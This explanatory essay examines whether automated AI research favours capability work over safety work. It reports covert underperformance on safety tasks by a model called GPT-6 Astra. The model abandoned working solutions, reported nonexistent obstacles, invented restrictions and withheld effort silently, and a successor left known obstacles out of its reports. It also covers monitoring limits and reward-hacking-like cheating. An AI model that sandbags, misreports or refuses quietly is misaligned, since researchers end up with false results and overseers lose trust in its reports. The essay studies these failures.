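Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They suspect that many varied, cheap attempts can replace some of the judgement that researchers call "taste". This seems right where a score can identify the good attempts. Without one, a person has to read them all, and people can read very little of what agents produce. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August. A monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. That system looks for dangerous behaviour rather than bad science, but the same shortage of human attention would limit checks for both.

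### Whether clear scores favour capability research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the weak-to-strong experiment, acknowledges that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capability research does. Developers can check whether a model writes better programs by running them, but they have no comparable test for whether it would betray them in a situation nobody has yet created.

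Suppose a capability project and a safety project each take 100 hours. Agents can do 80 hours of the capability project but only 60 of the safety project, because people have to decide what to measure and whether to believe the answer. If the agents' part takes almost no time, the capability project becomes about five times as fast and the safety project about 2.5 times as fast. The safety project now takes twice as long as the capability project, even though both have sped up. Adding more agents would not help, because people have to do all the remaining work.

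There is some evidence that this is happening. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's view that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the recent near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks. No one has measured a similar speed-up for safety. At OpenAI, pretraining researchers said they had developed some of the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Safety monitoring and post-training researchers credited every idea they named to people. Much of post-training makes models more capable, so this is not a clear split between capability and safety research.

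The July computing figures are evidence for the opposite, since safety's share of AI-driven research at Anthropic was twice its share of the company's research overall. Capability researchers, too, face questions whose answers have no score, such as which expensive training run to try next.

Automation probably favours capability research, though nobody knows by how much. Safety researchers can reduce the disadvantage by turning vague questions into tests that agents can work on. Wen and colleagues think designing such tests is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. Agents are still bad at it. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train or evaluate models, compared with 72% for answering technical questions, and METR had similarly poor results when it asked models to design evaluations. A bad test can also do harm. If agents spend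 thousands of hours raising a score for honesty, they may produce a model that does very well on that test but is no more honest elsewhere.

### A model that did less for safety

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was oddly unhelpful with safety research. It abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project, an evaluation of sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to a different model.

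OpenAI then ran a controlled test, which IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes. The researchers made pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capability research. They graded the work against a list of items the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version, and did not tell the user that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

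To find out what caused the gap, OpenAI removed some sessions from the comparison, choosing them by the model's actions and written reasoning.

| Sessions removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where the model's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those where it expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The gap nearly disappears only in the last row, so it is correlated with ethical doubt even when the model never states a decision to do less. This does not prove that the doubt caused the poor work, because some tasks may be both harder and more troubling, and removing them would also narrow the gap.

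Much safety research looks suspicious out of context. A researcher may ask a model to attack another model's safeguards, or to train one to misbehave so that others can practise catching it. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious about such requests. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits this explanation. OpenAI found no evidence in Astra's reasoning that it was hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research as part of a plan, but could not rule out motives that the reasoning did not show.

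The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, for reasons that remain unexplained. In some tests, one of the automated graders used at that stage rated covert underperformance somewhat more favourably than either refusing or doing the full job. A set of training examples also made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. The gap vanished when OpenAI subtracted the effect of those examples from the finished model, but further experiments did not show that the examples alone could produce the gap.

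Outside researchers mostly accept the explanation but disagree about how worried to be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who thinks safety research resembles what models learn to refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse openly. Neel Nanda, who also works on AI safety, replied to a less worried OpenAI employee that an aligned model would say it did not want to help. Nanda is right, because a researcher who gets a refusal can use another model or explain the purpose of the work, but one who gets a quietly bad result may conclude that a good method fails.

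The problem seems much rarer in ordinary use than in the test. Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests from OpenAI's staff, compared with 0.11% of capability requests. OpenAI says the true rate could be higher, because most of the gap in the test came from sessions where the reasoning didn't state such a decision.

If the test did reflect ordinary work, a company would need 60% more agents on safety than on capabilities to get the same output, which would be expensive but possible. False results are a worse problem, because extra agents of the same kind would repeat them. The cheating in Anthropic's experiments makes a method look better than it is, while the underperformance at OpenAI makes a method look worse. Having models from different developers do the same work would catch some of both errors.

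OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out two weeks after the study. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the model about as well aligned as its predecessor on most tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

### Who gets the agents

Even honest and capable agents add nothing to safety if a company uses them for something else. Similarly, when a company slows one kind of research, the freed chips don't go to safety unless somebody decides they should. For example, on 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips, making up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI does not report how much of this other work was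 about safety.

Some safety work already grows automatically as a company runs more agents. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the compute needed to run them. Ten times as many agents would therefore require roughly ten times as much monitoring. This monitoring protects against OpenAI's current agents, but it is not research into how to make later ones safe.

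A company could give safety research a fixed share of its agents' computing power. Safety research would then grow as fast as the company's use of AI, without the company having to hire at the same rate. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research is somewhat similar, since safety researchers can use the model during that time.

Headcounts will become an increasingly poor measure of the safety effort. If OpenAI's safety researchers increased their use of agents as much as their colleagues did, the 77% rise in human workweeks leaves out most of the growth. If they did not, safety fell further behind than that figure shows. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle this by publishing the agent hours they spend on safety and on capability research. They could also repeat the matched-task test on every new model, so that outsiders know whether an hour of an agent's work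 is as useful for safety research as for capability research.
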